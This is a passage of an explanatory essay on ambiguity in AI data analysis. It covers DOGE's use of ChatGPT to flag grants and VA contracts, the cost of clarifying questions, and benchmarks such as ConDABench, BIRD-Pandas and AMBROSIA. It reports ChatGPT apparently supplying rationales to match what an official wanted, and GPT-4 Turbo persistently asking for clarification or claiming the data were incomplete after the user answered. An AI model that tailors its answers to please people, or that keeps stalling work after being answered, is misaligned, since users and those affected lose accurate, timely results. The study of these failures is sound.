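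ChatGPT read the question very broadly. It answered yes for a project to recover ancient Jewish writings and for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. The words "at all" invited a broad reading, but defining DEI might not have prevented the answer about building codes, since it is hard to think of a definition that covers them. The court thought ChatGPT might have inferred what Fox was looking for and supplied reasons to match.

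Fox added the answers to the spreadsheets that DOGE used to choose grants for termination. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants to cancel, and only about 40 awards from the Biden administration survived. Fortune (2026) put the cuts at more than $100 million. The harm went beyond money, since some scholars said they had taken leave from their jobs, as the grants required. According to SDNY Blog, which covers the court, the judge later ruled that the terminations violated the First Amendment because the government had discriminated based on viewpoint. The judge did not base the ruling on the missing definition.

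The undefined term probably caused only a small part of the damage. DOGE also used keyword searches, and Fox and a colleague told the agency they wanted to cancel grants that didn't fit the new administration's priorities, whether or not they involved DEI. So few grants were spared that many would presumably have been canceled whatever ChatGPT answered.

The agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did notice the errors. On April 1, the day before Fox carried out most of the terminations, McDonald wrote that there was no justification for canceling projects whose listed rationale showed no DEI component. He didn't know that ChatGPT had written the rationales. Fox and the colleague rejected his recommendation. In the formula, an error costs only r once somebody notices it, but this is true only if that person can stop the result from being used.

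Undefined terms also played a part in a DOGE review of contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the military. ProPublica, a news organization, obtained the code and prompts in 2025. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, had told a model to flag contracts that did not directly support patient care. The prompt gave some examples of patient care but never explained what counted as "core medical/benefits," and it left the model to judge which equipment was "critical." The model interpreted the prompt narrowly and flagged several contracts for internet service in the department's offices. In one case, the explanation it generated was that the service was far removed from clinical care and that staff could probably provide it themselves.

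The review had other serious faults. The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and it valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands. It also flagged a contract to maintain the ceiling lifts that hospital workers use to move patients. This looks like another narrow reading of "patient care," but the model had failed to extract any information about that contract, so a better definition alone wouldn't have prevented the flag.

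It is hard to tell how much harm the model's reading caused. Lavingia told ProPublica that other people made the decisions and that no contract ended without human review. Many inside the department said they couldn't see who had made the final decisions. ProPublica also reported that two senators later asked the department's inspector general to investigate the cancellation of hundreds of contracts.

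A third government case is less certain. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) wanted to identify recruits who were already law enforcement officers, because they needed only four weeks of online training. Other recruits were supposed to take an eight-week course in person. The Independent reports that the agency's AI tool selected every applicant whose résumé contained the word "officer," including people who wrote that they hoped to become ICE officers. Many new recruits went to field offices without proper training, according to an NBC News report reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *ICE error meant some recruits were sent into field offices* (2026). The account comes from two unnamed officials and doesn't establish whether the tool was a language model or a simple keyword search.

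In finance and health, the evidence comes mostly from experiments. Nobody traded on the conflicting trends in the SPY experiment, and the physicians' questions concerned a demonstration database of 100 patients. *PublicAgent* (Montazeri, Feng and Sha, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of a journalist who asks how common high blood pressure is among American adults. The paper's system proposes counting people aged 18 or older with a reading of at least 140/90. A cutoff of 130/80 would count more people, and a health department that planned around the wrong figure could open too many clinics or too few.

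Montazeri and colleagues also tested their system with parts removed. Without the step that finds the data or the step that analyzes them, the system often failed completely. Without the step that clarifies the question, the quality of its reports declined but did not collapse. The smaller effect suggests that clarification matters less, but it would also be expected if the main risk of skipping clarification were a complete and plausible report about the wrong thing.

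## Asking before answering

A model that asks before it calculates has to list the decisions a question leaves open, work out which of them could change the result, and ask the user about those before computing the answer. For the question about average delivery time, the open decisions include which date to count from and how many decimals to report. The model has the data, so it can try each option before it asks. Counting from the order date instead of the dispatch date raises the average from 2.6 days to 6.1, so the model may need to ask about the date, but it doesn't need to ask about rounding. Some decisions are harder to test. Eighteen of the 40 orders had not arrived, and the model can't tell from the file how much they would change the average once they did.

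### When a question is worth the interruption

The expected cost of a silent choice is (1 − p) × h, where p is the chance of picking the intended reading and h is the average cost of a wrong one, noticed or not. Let c be the cost of asking, including the time the user needs to read the question, reply and get back to work. If the reply would settle the reading, the model should ask when

c < (1 − p) × h

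or, equivalently, when p < 1 − c/h.

In the earlier example with ten hours of wasted work, h is 310 minutes. If a question takes two minutes of the user's time, the model should ask unless it is more than 99.4% sure of its reading. For the rough sales chart, h is only three minutes, and the model should ask only if it is less than 33% sure. With a fixed rule such as "ask when less than 90% confident", the model would ask too rarely in the first case and too often in the second.

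A reply often resolves only part of the ambiguity. If it raises the chance of a right answer from p to p′, the question is worth (p′ − p) × h − c, and the model should start with the question that has the highest value. The example of the two bank branches shows why that question may not be about the vaguest word. Suppose the model thinks there is a 90% chance that "efficiency ratio" means cost over revenue and a 10% chance that it means loans per staff hour, while the quarter and the year are equally likely. Before the model asks anything, A and B are equally likely to be the right branch. This is still true if the manager names only the measure, so asking about the measure alone doesn't raise the chance of a right answer. If the manager names only the period, the chance rises from 50% to 90%.

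If both measures were also equally likely, asking either question alone would not help, but asking both would raise the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 100%. A method that evaluates questions one at a time would therefore ask neither.

Other methods choose the question that most reduces uncertainty about what the user meant, whether or not the interpretation affects the result. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025) describes one such system, which generates candidate queries, asks about the choice that should narrow them down the most, and updates the candidates after the user replies.

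Testing whether a model asks valuable questions is hard because the tester has to know how valuable each answer is. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) turns each decision into an optimization problem, so that a solver, rather than a person, can compute how much worse the plan could be if a given fact stayed unknown. The test also includes controls for facts that leave the plan unchanged.

### Estimating the value with a language model

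In ordinary use there is no solver, so the model has to estimate these quantities itself. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built REVOIR, a method that does this without extra training, and tested it on ambiguous general-knowledge questions.

1. A language model proposes five guesses about what the user wants and weights each by how well it fits the conversation.
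2. The model drafts an answer and scores it against every guess. The weighted average is the value of answering now.
3. The model writes five possible clarifying questions. For each, it simulates a user's reply, updates the weights and scores the answer it would then give.
4. The method subtracts the cost of the messages. A question of up to 100 words and a reply of up to 50 are free, and the cost then rises with length.
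5. If the best question is worth more than answering now, the model asks it. Otherwise it answers.

Models gave better answers with the method than when they decided for themselves whether to ask. A version that chose questions by how much they reduced uncertainty was about as accurate, but with GPT-5.4 mini the uncertainty-based methods asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason for longer was not a substitute for the method, and at higher reasoning settings the model asked very few questions.

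Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tried the method on simulated household tasks, such as making an omelet for someone who wants non-dairy milk but hasn't said so. With examples of other users in the prompt, the method satisfied 56% to 59% of the hidden preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions in these tasks, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions as that model. Without the examples, it satisfied about 50%, nearly the same as a system that always asked, but asked one eleventh as many questions.

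When the simulated user could correct a wrong answer afterward, the method asked fewer questions. In a test with a small Llama model, it also needed fewer clarifications in total than the other methods, counting the corrections. Asking less makes sense if users can correct wrong answers easily and reliably. The simulated user knew the intended meaning and objected to answers that missed it, but real users often don't notice when a model has misread their question, so a data analysis tool that relied on their corrections would ask too few questions.

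Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, used a similar calculation and varied the penalty for asking a question. In one test, the model had to guess an animal, worth 1 point, or diagnose a disease, worth 10. They compared their method with alternatives such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model reached a set level of confidence. The alternatives had an advantage because the researchers tried nine settings and kept the best one for each penalty. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash follow.

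| Cost per question | Score of the value-of-information method | Best alternative after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (no questions) |

Across all their tests, the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In the last row, however, it did worse than never asking. A method that asks only when it expects a net gain should do at least as well, on average, as one that never asks, provided its probabilities are right, so it must have overestimated the value of the answers. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals and less so for diseases. A model that assigns 95% probability to the wrong definition of "efficiency ratio" would make the opposite mistake and underestimate the value of asking.

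### Asking a simulated user about data

Unlike those tests, ConDABench, which Dutta and colleagues published in October 2025, requires a model to calculate something from a data file. A language model extracted questions and answers from 338 articles about public data sets, most of them from TidyTuesday, a weekly community project. Another model then tried to write code that reproduced each published answer, with hints from a reviewer model that knew the answer but was not supposed to reveal it. Of 2,398 candidate problems, 1,420 passed. Human experts checked 275 of these and found that about 93% needed no correction.

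The code matters because it records choices that the articles leave out. One example concerns the correlation between budget and rating among low-budget horror movies, published as −0.1259. The article extract doesn't define "low-budget," but the code that reproduces the figure uses a cutoff of $1 million. GPT-4o plays the user and can consult this code, which is hidden from the model being tested. If the tested model asks what "low-budget" means, the simulated user gives the cutoff. If it assumes a different cutoff, the simulated user lets it continue, and the conversation ends with a wrong answer.

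OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 81.06% overall. On the 103 "deep" problems, where the code-writing model had needed at least three rounds to reproduce the answer, o3 scored 54.37%. Newer models generally scored higher and took fewer turns. Dutta and colleagues conclude that models are learning to do more with less interaction and are not necessarily becoming better collaborators.

The trend shows that a long conversation is not a sign of quality. Gemini 1.5 Pro had long sessions and low scores, and in one setup GPT-4 Turbo kept asking for clarification or insisting that the data were incomplete after the user had replied. But models also tended to take more turns on problems they got wrong, so hard problems may have caused both the long conversations and the low scores. We also can't tell from the number of turns whether a newer model asked one well-chosen question or guessed the cutoff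 correctly.

ConDABench probably favors guessing because of how its problems were selected. For 1,317 of the 1,420 problems, the code-writing model reproduced the published answer in fewer than three rounds, without asking a user what a term meant. In those cases, the article's definition was either a model's usual default or close enough to find with a hint. A newer model with similar defaults could score well without asking any questions. It would do worse for a film studio that used "low-budget" to mean anything under $10 million, but ConDABench cannot test that.

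The results also depend on which model simulates the user. GPT-4o's score rose from 59% to 63% when Qwen3-32B replaced it as the simulated user. The newest models in the study date from mid-2025, so the trend may have changed since.

### The decisions that models don't ask about

Hu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Asking but Missing*, separated asking from answering, which makes it easier to see where a conversation fails. They tested twelve models on BIRD-Pandas, a set of 1,534 questions about 11 databases. Each question requires a short Python program. Before writing any code, the model listed the decisions it considered open and wrote clarifying questions about them. A direct query answered the questions about the data, and another language model, which could see the benchmark's reference program, answered the rest in plain language. The model then wrote its program.

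Accuracy rose for all twelve models. For four of them, Hu and colleagues traced each remaining failure to the first stage that went wrong.

| Model | Accuracy without asking | Accuracy after asking | Share of remaining failures due to a decision it never asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.36% | 81.68% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59.91% | 77.84% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.06% | 74.97% | 67.2% |
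| Qwen3-Max | 62.78% | 73.66% | 38.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 37.94% | 66.36% | Not analyzed |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.98% | 13.30% | Not analyzed |

In the failed cases, the reference program depended on 84% of the decisions the models asked about. But the models' questions covered only 75% of the decisions in those programs, and 43% when the wording, the database and the accompanying notes gave no clue. Qwen3-Max missed fewer decisions than the other models but failed more often later, because a reply was too vague or its program didn't use the reply or used it wrongly. A language model assigned these causes, and human annotators agreed with it on 84% of a sample of 120 failures.

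One such omission occurred when the user asked which school in Contra Costa had the most test takers. Qwen3.6-27B asked which county column to use, how to break ties, which name to display and what to do about missing counts, and it got an answer to each question. But it didn't ask whether to exclude the table's summary rows, which had no school name, so its program returned an empty value instead of Dougherty Valley High. Nobody asking this question would want an empty value, so the model could have fixed the problem without the user's help if it had run the program and looked at the result.

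A checklist helped a great deal. The full prompt told the models to check five kinds of decision:

- which tables, columns or values the question refers to
- which rules decide what counts, such as a threshold or a time limit
- how to calculate the result, including how to count and remove duplicates
- what the output should contain, including the number of rows and the treatment of ties
- what to do in edge cases, such as missing values or division by zero

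A free-form request to list open decisions raised three models' accuracy by 3.2 to 10.4 points over direct answering. The checklist added another 9.7 to 18.0 points. It was based on errors that three models had made on the same benchmark, so it may suit these questions better than others. However, it also helped two models whose errors were not used to create it, including GPT-5.4 mini, which gained the most.

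The main caveat is that the answers came from the reference program, which stands in for what a user wants. A real user might have wanted something else, or might not have known. Jin and Zhu found many faulty reference queries in BIRD, the source of these questions, and a model that asks about a faulty step will learn to repeat the fault. Some of the gain may therefore come from finding out what the annotators did.

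Asking questions also carried no penalty. More than half of the prompts led to at least one question, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro the net gain was 143 correct answers, so it interrupted the imaginary user more than five times for each additional correct answer. By the threshold above, that is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is more than five times as bad as an interruption. With questions, Gemini corrected 210 answers but got 67 wrong that it had answered correctly without asking. Hu and colleagues suggest that the extra text may have changed how the model made the decisions it hadn't asked about. Processing time roughly doubled for the three reasoning models, not counting the time a person would need to reply.

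### Questions in text-to-SQL systems

Earlier text-to-SQL research mostly gave the model a finished conversation. PRACTIQ, a 2025 data set, altered existing questions and databases to make the questions ambiguous or unanswerable, then had a language model turn each case into a fixed four-turn conversation. As Sullutrone and colleagues point out, such a conversation already contains the clarifying question, so it can't test whether a system would have asked it.

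The ABISS benchmark replaces scripted replies with a simulated user who answers whatever the system asks, for up to three rounds. Researchers used it to test eight open models. When the models had to diagnose the type of problem first and rely on their own diagnosis, they asked a question in only 41% of the ambiguous conversations. When the researchers supplied the correct diagnosis, such as that the word "recent" was too vague, the models asked in 99.5%. Nearly all of these questions addressed the main ambiguity, yet only 32% of the final queries were correct on one set of databases and 40% on the other.

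Sullutrone and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty is in writing the final query after a useful reply. This may be compatible with the seemingly conflicting result of Hu and colleagues, who traced most failures in three of four models to questions the models never asked. The simulated user in ABISS would also answer questions about secondary matters, such as the order of the results, but only about 6% of the models' questions concerned these. A query can fail on a secondary choice even when the user has explained what "recent" means. Faulty reference queries probably also contributed to the failures, since human experts judged only 75% of a sample of the ABISS queries correct.

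BIRD-Interact, which Huo and others released in 2025, gives an agent a database and a simulated user, and limits how much it can ask. Liu and Erdelt (2026), in *Two Surfaces of Ambiguity*, used a 300-task version to study what an agent should ask about. They compared two ways of finding the choices a question leaves open. In one, the model reads the question and lists what is unclear. In the other, it writes ten SQL queries that interpret the question differently, then looks for the choices that differ between them. The table shows the share of known ambiguities that each method found with MiniMax-M2.5, one of four models they tested.

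| Open decision | Reading the question | Comparing draft queries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended operation or ranking, such as "top" | 95% | 89% | 97% |
| Sort direction | 63% | 53% | 73% |
| How to combine tables with missing matches | 38% | 86% | 89% |
| Treatment of missing values | 17% | 38% | 40% |
| Rounding | 7% | 15% | 19% |

The other models showed a similar pattern, though the advantage of draft queries for combining tables was smaller. Some choices become apparent only when the model has to write the code. In one task, the user wanted a function for a vehicle's completion status. The model asked about the format of the result after reading the request, but after comparing drafts it asked what should happen if the total distance was zero.

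Xu and colleagues found that models often returned the same interpretation every time they were sampled. Liu and Erdelt's method may avoid this problem because it uses a single prompt to request ten different interpretations. It found about as many ambiguities as ten separate runs, with far less computation.

However, finding more ambiguities did not make the agents more successful. With GLM-4.5-Air, the share of tasks solved in the first phase rose from 16.3% to 25.7% when the agent received the questions found by reading, and was 25.3% when it received the questions from both approaches. The combined list had about ten questions per task, but the agent could ask only three. Many of the additional questions also concerned details that BIRD-Interact treats as unimportant. Liu and Erdelt suggest ranking the questions to put the critical ones first. A value-of-information estimate could provide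 that ranking.

Another system, AmbiSQL, makes it easier for users to reply to clarifying questions. According to Liu and Erdelt, it checks a user's question against a list of seven kinds of ambiguity and offers multiple-choice answers. Its test set contained only 40 ambiguous queries, too few to show much about how well the list works for other databases.

### Too many questions, poor answers and no one to ask

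An extra question is worth asking only if its benefit outweighs the burden of asking it. When Dong and colleagues had a model ask a fixed number of questions, its score rose with the number at first, then fell as the burden outweighed what the model learned. That burden can exceed the few seconds it takes to reply. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites older research in which the timing of interruptions affected how people's work turned out, and people took time to recover from badly timed ones.

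There is little evidence about how many clarifying questions people will tolerate in data analysis. The physicians who preferred a hospital database interface that could ask such questions usually faced only one round of them, so their preference doesn't show that they would accept ten questions about a single query.

Users may also be unable to answer the model's question. In one BIRD-Interact task, about museum artifacts from different dynasties, comparing drafts led the model to ask about "LEFT JOIN vs INNER JOIN." A curator is unlikely to know the difference, but could say whether a dynasty with missing records should still appear in the list. Liu and Erdelt propose showing users the different results instead, though they didn't test this. For the delivery question, the model could give both averages and ask which one the user needs.

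Asking is less useful when the user might give the wrong answer. Suppose the model's guess would be right 70% of the time, and the user would choose the right definition 80% of the time. In the ten-hour example, asking would then save 31 minutes, before subtracting the time lost to the interruption, instead of the 93 it would save if the user were always right. If the user were right only 60% of the time, a model that followed the reply would do worse than one that guessed. The error would also be harder to find later, because the user would have confirmed the wrong definition.

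The benchmarks hardly test what happens when users give unreliable answers. Human annotators judged that 96% of the simulated users' replies in ABISS correctly reflected the hidden information, and Sullutrone and colleagues acknowledge that their users are never vague, mistaken or inclined to change their minds. ConDABench and the experiment by Hu and colleagues took their answers from working code. Real users will often be less reliable, so the gains from asking will probably be smaller.

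An agent that works unattended may get no reply for hours. If it reaches an open decision at 6 p.m. and the user returns at 9 a.m., asking delays the work by 900 minutes. If a minute of delay were as bad as a minute of wasted work, a guess with an expected loss of 93 minutes would be much better than asking. The agent should wait if the delay does almost no harm, or if the next step would delete a backup that nobody can restore. The simulated users in these benchmarks reply at once, so the results don't show how well agents judge whether to wait.

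The agent can avoid some of the delay by asking before the user leaves. In the household tasks, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method asked all its questions before making a plan, and it did better than competing methods that could ask at any point. In data analysis, though, an agent that only reads the request will overlook choices that appear in the code. It would do better to draft a few versions of the program while the user is still there, compare their results, and ask about the differences that matter.

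## Stating the assumption or answering several readings

When nobody is there to reply, or a clarifying question isn't worth the interruption, a model can answer one reading and state which one it used, or answer several and label each result. Both approaches suit users who deliberately leave the choice to the system, because they get a result without having to reply first.

For the two bank branches, an answer with a stated assumption could be: "Branch B was better, at 55% against 60% for branch A. This is cost divided by revenue for last quarter, including all recorded costs, so lower is better." A manager who wanted the yearly figure can see that this one is quarterly. But the answer doesn't show that the yearly figure would favor A, so a manager with no particular period in mind may just accept it. An answer that covers all four readings avoids this problem: "On cost over revenue, branch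 B was better last quarter and A was better over the year. On loans per staff hour, A was better last quarter and B was better over the year." A four-line table like the earlier one would add the figures.

With all four results, the manager can see that which branch is better depends on what they want to measure. "B is better" sounds like a general verdict, which these figures don't support.

### What disclosure saves

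In the earlier example with ten hours of wasted work, a silent choice costs 93 minutes on average if users notice half of the wrong readings. If a stated assumption raised that share to 90%, the expected cost would be

0.3 × (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 600) = 23.4 minutes

The statement takes a few seconds to read and saves more than an hour. A two-minute clarifying question would save even more time if someone were there to answer it correctly. For the rough sales chart, the same improvement reduces the time lost from 0.9 minutes to 0.42.

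Giving several labeled answers can also save the 20 minutes of rework, since a user who finds the intended reading in the list doesn't have to ask again.

These estimates depend on people reading what the model discloses. If only half of them read the stated assumption and the rest notice errors as often as before, the expected time lost rises from 23.4 to 58.2 minutes. The 90% figure is also invented, and user studies offer only indirect evidence about the real one.

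### Whether people read it

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) set out to study how the presentation of explanations affects trust in an AI system that supports decisions. The data analysis showed that participants had not read every explanation in detail, contrary to the study's original assumption.

Experiments can hide this problem by putting the explanation in front of people. In one example from *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, a chatbot reports that 31.3% of a shop's mobile users in South Africa abandon their sessions between filling a cart and checking out, without making clear what the percentage is a share of. The chatbot had subtracted the 36% of all these users who reached the checkout from the 67.3% who put something in a cart. As a share of only the users who had filled a cart, the figure would be 46.5%. The paper's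 system shows the filters, the steps and the subtraction in a panel when a user points at the number. In the experiments, however, the panel was already open beside each statement, so the good results show what people can do with an explanation they are looking at, but not how many would open it.

In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people with no training in data visualization work more freely, using ChatGPT to make and interpret charts in 60 sessions. Two participants got almost identical line charts of film budgets and box-office takings, except that the trends were opposite. One chart used the yearly average and the other the yearly total, which can rise while the average falls if studios release more films. ChatGPT often made such choices without disclosing them, and the researchers counted only three attempts to check the data or the method in all the sessions.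 Five participants said that explicit reasons for the choices would increase their trust, though this doesn't mean they would catch more errors.

Partial disclosure can also mislead, because someone who reads a careful explanation of one choice may assume that there were no others. The researchers also sent the opening prompts of the 60 sessions to Gemini and Claude. Gemini justified its choices in 15 responses, compared with five for Claude and four for ChatGPT. But in one case, Gemini explained why it had used box-office takings to represent market potential, but not why it had left out some film genres.

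The wording of the disclosure probably matters too. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), phrases such as "AI can make mistakes" got consistently low ratings, while people responded well to language that encouraged them to check the results. The researchers warn that repeating the same notice after every prompt may be unhelpful or disliked. A stated assumption changes with the question and tells the user what to check. But these were ratings of phrases, and people may like being encouraged to check results without actually doing it.

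Even specific warnings can fail to get attention. *MUSE* (2026) describes a system that warns users about problems in AI-written data-science work. Unverified assumptions about the structure of the data made up 56% of the recurring mistakes the researchers found. Yet participants in the user study responded to few warnings about how the AI had interpreted the data or the subject. They revised the work in response to two and asked about one. These numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion, and some users may have read a warning and agreed with the AI's assumption.

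### Training a model to give several answers

Models have been poor at listing the readings of a question. Saparina and Lapata's 2024 text-to-SQL benchmark, AMBROSIA, contains 846 small databases from 16 fields, such as banking and health. A language model generated each database to make a particular kind of question ambiguous, and people wrote the questions and their interpretations. The best model at the time, Llama 3 70B, found 31% of the correct queries for ambiguous questions and 66% for clear ones. The models often captured only one interpretation.

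The same two researchers later trained a model to do better, in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, first released in November 2025. The model reasons about what the user could mean, then writes up to five interpretations, each followed by its answer. For "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget," it should write one query that applies the budget to both genres and another that applies the budget only to thrillers.

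The training uses reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 responses to each training question, and a program compares the answers in each response with the known valid ones. It pairs them so that no valid answer counts twice, then calculates a reward:

- for an ambiguous question, reward = valid answers found ÷ all valid answers
- for a clear question, reward = valid answers found ÷ answers given

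For the film question, a response with one of the two queries earns a reward of 0.5, and a response with both earns 1. For a clear question, the correct answer alone earns 1, but adding one unnecessary alternative halves the reward. Extra wrong answers to an ambiguous question don't lower the reward, so the model has to learn from the clear questions not to add unnecessary answers. For answers in ordinary language, the program gives partial credit based on shared words.

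Training data for this method is easier to collect because it needs only the valid answers, with no written interpretations or clarifying questions. The researchers repeated the ambiguous questions in the training data until they outnumbered the clear ones three to one. Without this step, the share of ambiguous AMBROSIA questions for which the model found every reading fell from 74.1% to 9.2%. When most training questions are clear, the model is usually rewarded for giving a single answer and learns to give one to every question.

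The trained model was a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. The next table compares it with larger models that were only prompted to list the interpretations, and with a copy trained to imitate example answers.

| Model | Ambiguous questions: valid readings found | Ambiguous questions: every reading found | Clear questions: share of answers given that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, instructions only | 22.5% | 3.8% | 18.8% |
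| Qwen3 235B, instructions only | 46.2% | 18.3% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, instructions only | 49.5% | 14.5% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.4 at high effort, instructions only | 50.3% | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, imitation | 68.5% | 58.8% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, reinforcement learning | 82.4% | 74.1% | 74.7% |

AMBROSIA's ambiguous questions have two or three readings each, 2.3 on average, so a model that always gave exactly one correct query would score about 45%. GPT-5.4 did only slightly better, finding about half of the readings, even though its instructions asked for every interpretation.

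The comparison favors the small model, which was trained on the same kind of questions. A fairer test is AmbiQT, another text-to-SQL benchmark, which none of the models had trained on. The small model found every reading for 49.1% of the questions there, compared with 38.2% for the much larger Qwen3 235B and 9.1% for the copy trained by imitation. Its training therefore carried over to other databases, though it still missed at least one reading for about half of the questions.

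The researchers also compared listing several answers with asking a clarifying question. The same trained model asked an open question about each ambiguous AMBROSIA request, a larger model supplied every reply a user might give, and the trained model then answered each one. It covered all the readings for 63.4% of the questions this way, against 74.1% when it listed them directly. This suggests that a clarifying question can lose readings the model had already found, but it doesn't show that listing is always better, because the researchers hadn't trained the model to ask questions.

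The labels are mostly reliable. People who checked a sample judged that about 90% of the interpretations fitted their answers. The main weakness is that the model also lists alternatives for clear questions. On Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, only 40.7% of its answers to clear questions were correct, compared with 40.6% before training. The researchers think that when safety is at stake, giving too many interpretations is better than silently choosing the wrong one. That is reasonable for a drug dose, but in everyday analysis, a user who keeps getting unnecessary alternatives will probably stop reading them, even when they are needed.

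### Choices the model doesn't notice

A model can disclose only the ambiguities it detects, and it detects few unless told to look for them. Osés Grijalba, Ureña-López and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 ambiguous questions about 20 tables for *The Problem of Ambiguity in Table Question Answering*. One example is how many points John has, when the table includes two people called John. A model got credit if it mentioned that there were several valid answers, listed them, or explained the ambiguity another way.

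The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did this for 52 of the 300 questions when it had the whole table in its prompt. When it wrote code from a short description of the table, it did so for only 15, and no other model did better. Its accuracy on clear questions was about the same either way (78.9% and 80.8%). Code is the usual method for large files, so a data-analysis tool may calculate well but be unlikely to notice the second John. Stating an assumption without mentioning an alternative would presumably have earned no credit, so the test may understate how often models disclosed their choices.

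Telling a model to look for ambiguity makes it report more ambiguities, but many of those reports are useless. Hammad and Nojiri (2026), in *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition*, tested this on particle physics. Their system reads a written plan for an analysis before any code exists. It picks out up to three ambiguous phrases, explains why each one matters, and offers two interpretations. If the plan calls for "exactly one lepton," the system may flag the phrase because it doesn't specify whether electrons and muons count together. If they do, a collision that produced one of each would fail the test. It would pass if the program counted the two kinds separately and accepted exactly one of either.

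Six open models each processed the same plan ten times and produced 172 reports. Hammad and Nojiri, with initial help from ChatGPT, judged 38 reports useful, 79 partly useful and 55 beside the point. "Partly useful" could mean that the question was badly worded or that the plan had already answered it. The two largest models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, produced 30 of the 38 useful reports.

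In a later test, a model with 32 billion parameters read seven plans ten times each, with instructions to leave out anything the plan had settled. Of its 208 reports, 143 were about points the plan had settled, and only 47 identified an open choice. The researchers had already clarified two of the seven plans, so those contained less ambiguity to find. Even so, a physicist would have had to read more than four reports, on average, to find one open choice.

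The model found more ambiguities when it was not limited to three reports. In one plan, it was unclear which jets (sprays of particles) a filter covered. The model reported this in nine of ten runs without the limit, but only once with it. However, it produced more than eight reports per run without the limit, so the user would have had to sort the important ones from the rest.

Another approach is to work out the assumptions from the finished program. In Hammad and Nojiri's system, a second step describes how the code carries out each instruction, and a third step compares that description with the plan. One plan called for a chart covering masses from 100 to 250 GeV (a unit physicists use for particle masses). In nine of ten runs, the program also discarded every collision outside that range, which left 1,205 collisions instead of 1,777. None of the nine descriptions revealed the extra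 filter. The second step works through the plan's instructions, so it can easily miss something the program does without an instruction.

In eight runs, the program also measured the distance to the wrong jet. This time every description showed the mistake, but the model that compared the descriptions with the plan caught it only once. A reader can therefore miss a mistake even when the description discloses it accurately and the reader has the original request to compare it with.

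### When the readings multiply

Five open decisions with two options each give 2⁵ = 32 readings. A model can run all 32 calculations quickly, but hardly anyone would study 32 results to compare two branches. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* limits its model to five interpretations and suggests that a clarifying question may be better when there are more. In AmbigQA, the set of general-knowledge questions, about 7% of questions have more than five interpretations, and one has 41.

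The model can shorten the list by reporting only the choices that change the conclusion. If branch A came out ahead in 28 of the 32 readings and B led only when the program left out renewed loans, the model would only need to mention that exception. Leading in 28 of 32 readings doesn't mean that A has an 87.5% chance of being the right answer. The readings aren't equally likely, and the manager may have meant one of the other four.

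The model can also start from one reading and change one decision at a time, which takes six calculations instead of 32. The results can mislead when decisions interact. With the two branches, suppose the model starts from cost over revenue for the last quarter, which favors B. Changing only the measure gives A, and so does changing only the period. The manager might conclude that A is the safer choice, although changing both gives B again.

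For charts, Lee and colleagues recommend placing each important choice beside the result it affects and letting users open the minor details. This keeps the answer short, but the model has to identify the important choices.

### Letting users change the assumption

A program can let the user switch between readings instead of listing them. The manager could choose the measure from one menu and the period from another. Switching from the quarter to the year would change the better branch from B to A. The idea is older than large language models. Lee and colleagues describe Eviza, an earlier system for asking questions about charts, which gave users on-screen controls to settle what an ambiguous term meant.

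*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024) applies the idea to a whole analysis. After a user uploads a file and describes the task, the model lists its assumptions about the columns, such as their units and data types, and about what the output should contain. The user can edit, add, remove or reorder these assumptions to steer the result. For the question about delivery times, the user could replace the dispatch date with the order date in the list instead of searching the code for it.

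Controls also avoid some of the problems models have with corrections in conversation. In the chart study, 11 of 16 attempts to remove clutter from a chart by asking ChatGPT failed, and one participant complained that a small adjustment had "completely wrecked the entire chart." A menu can change the time period without altering anything else, while a model can rewrite everything in response to a worded request. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend controls for filters, axes, the choice between an average and a total, and similar settings, with a preview of each change.

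A language model can now build an interactive what-if interface for a single question. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) describes interfaces with adjustable inputs, a linked chart and a prediction that updates as the user changes the inputs. When three models each wrote the whole program in one step, the interfaces usually had the right outcome and type of analysis. The most common mismatches were in the user's goal and the limits they had set. An interface whose controls all work can therefore still answer a different question from the one the user asked.

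A menu also helps only those who use it. People who tried to check anything only three times in 60 sessions will probably leave most controls unchanged. If changing the period would change which branch is better, the model should include that in the answer as well as in the menu.

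## Defining terms before anyone asks

If a bank's managers keep asking about efficiency, the bank can define the word once so that the model doesn't have to pick a formula each time. Many companies record such definitions in a semantic layer, a maintained set of definitions that ties business terms to exact calculations on a database. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as giving the model an easier task, because it only has to match the question to approved terms, which the layer maps to SQL.

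### From "efficiency" to a query

An entry for the invented bank might look like this:

```yaml
metric: efficiency_ratio
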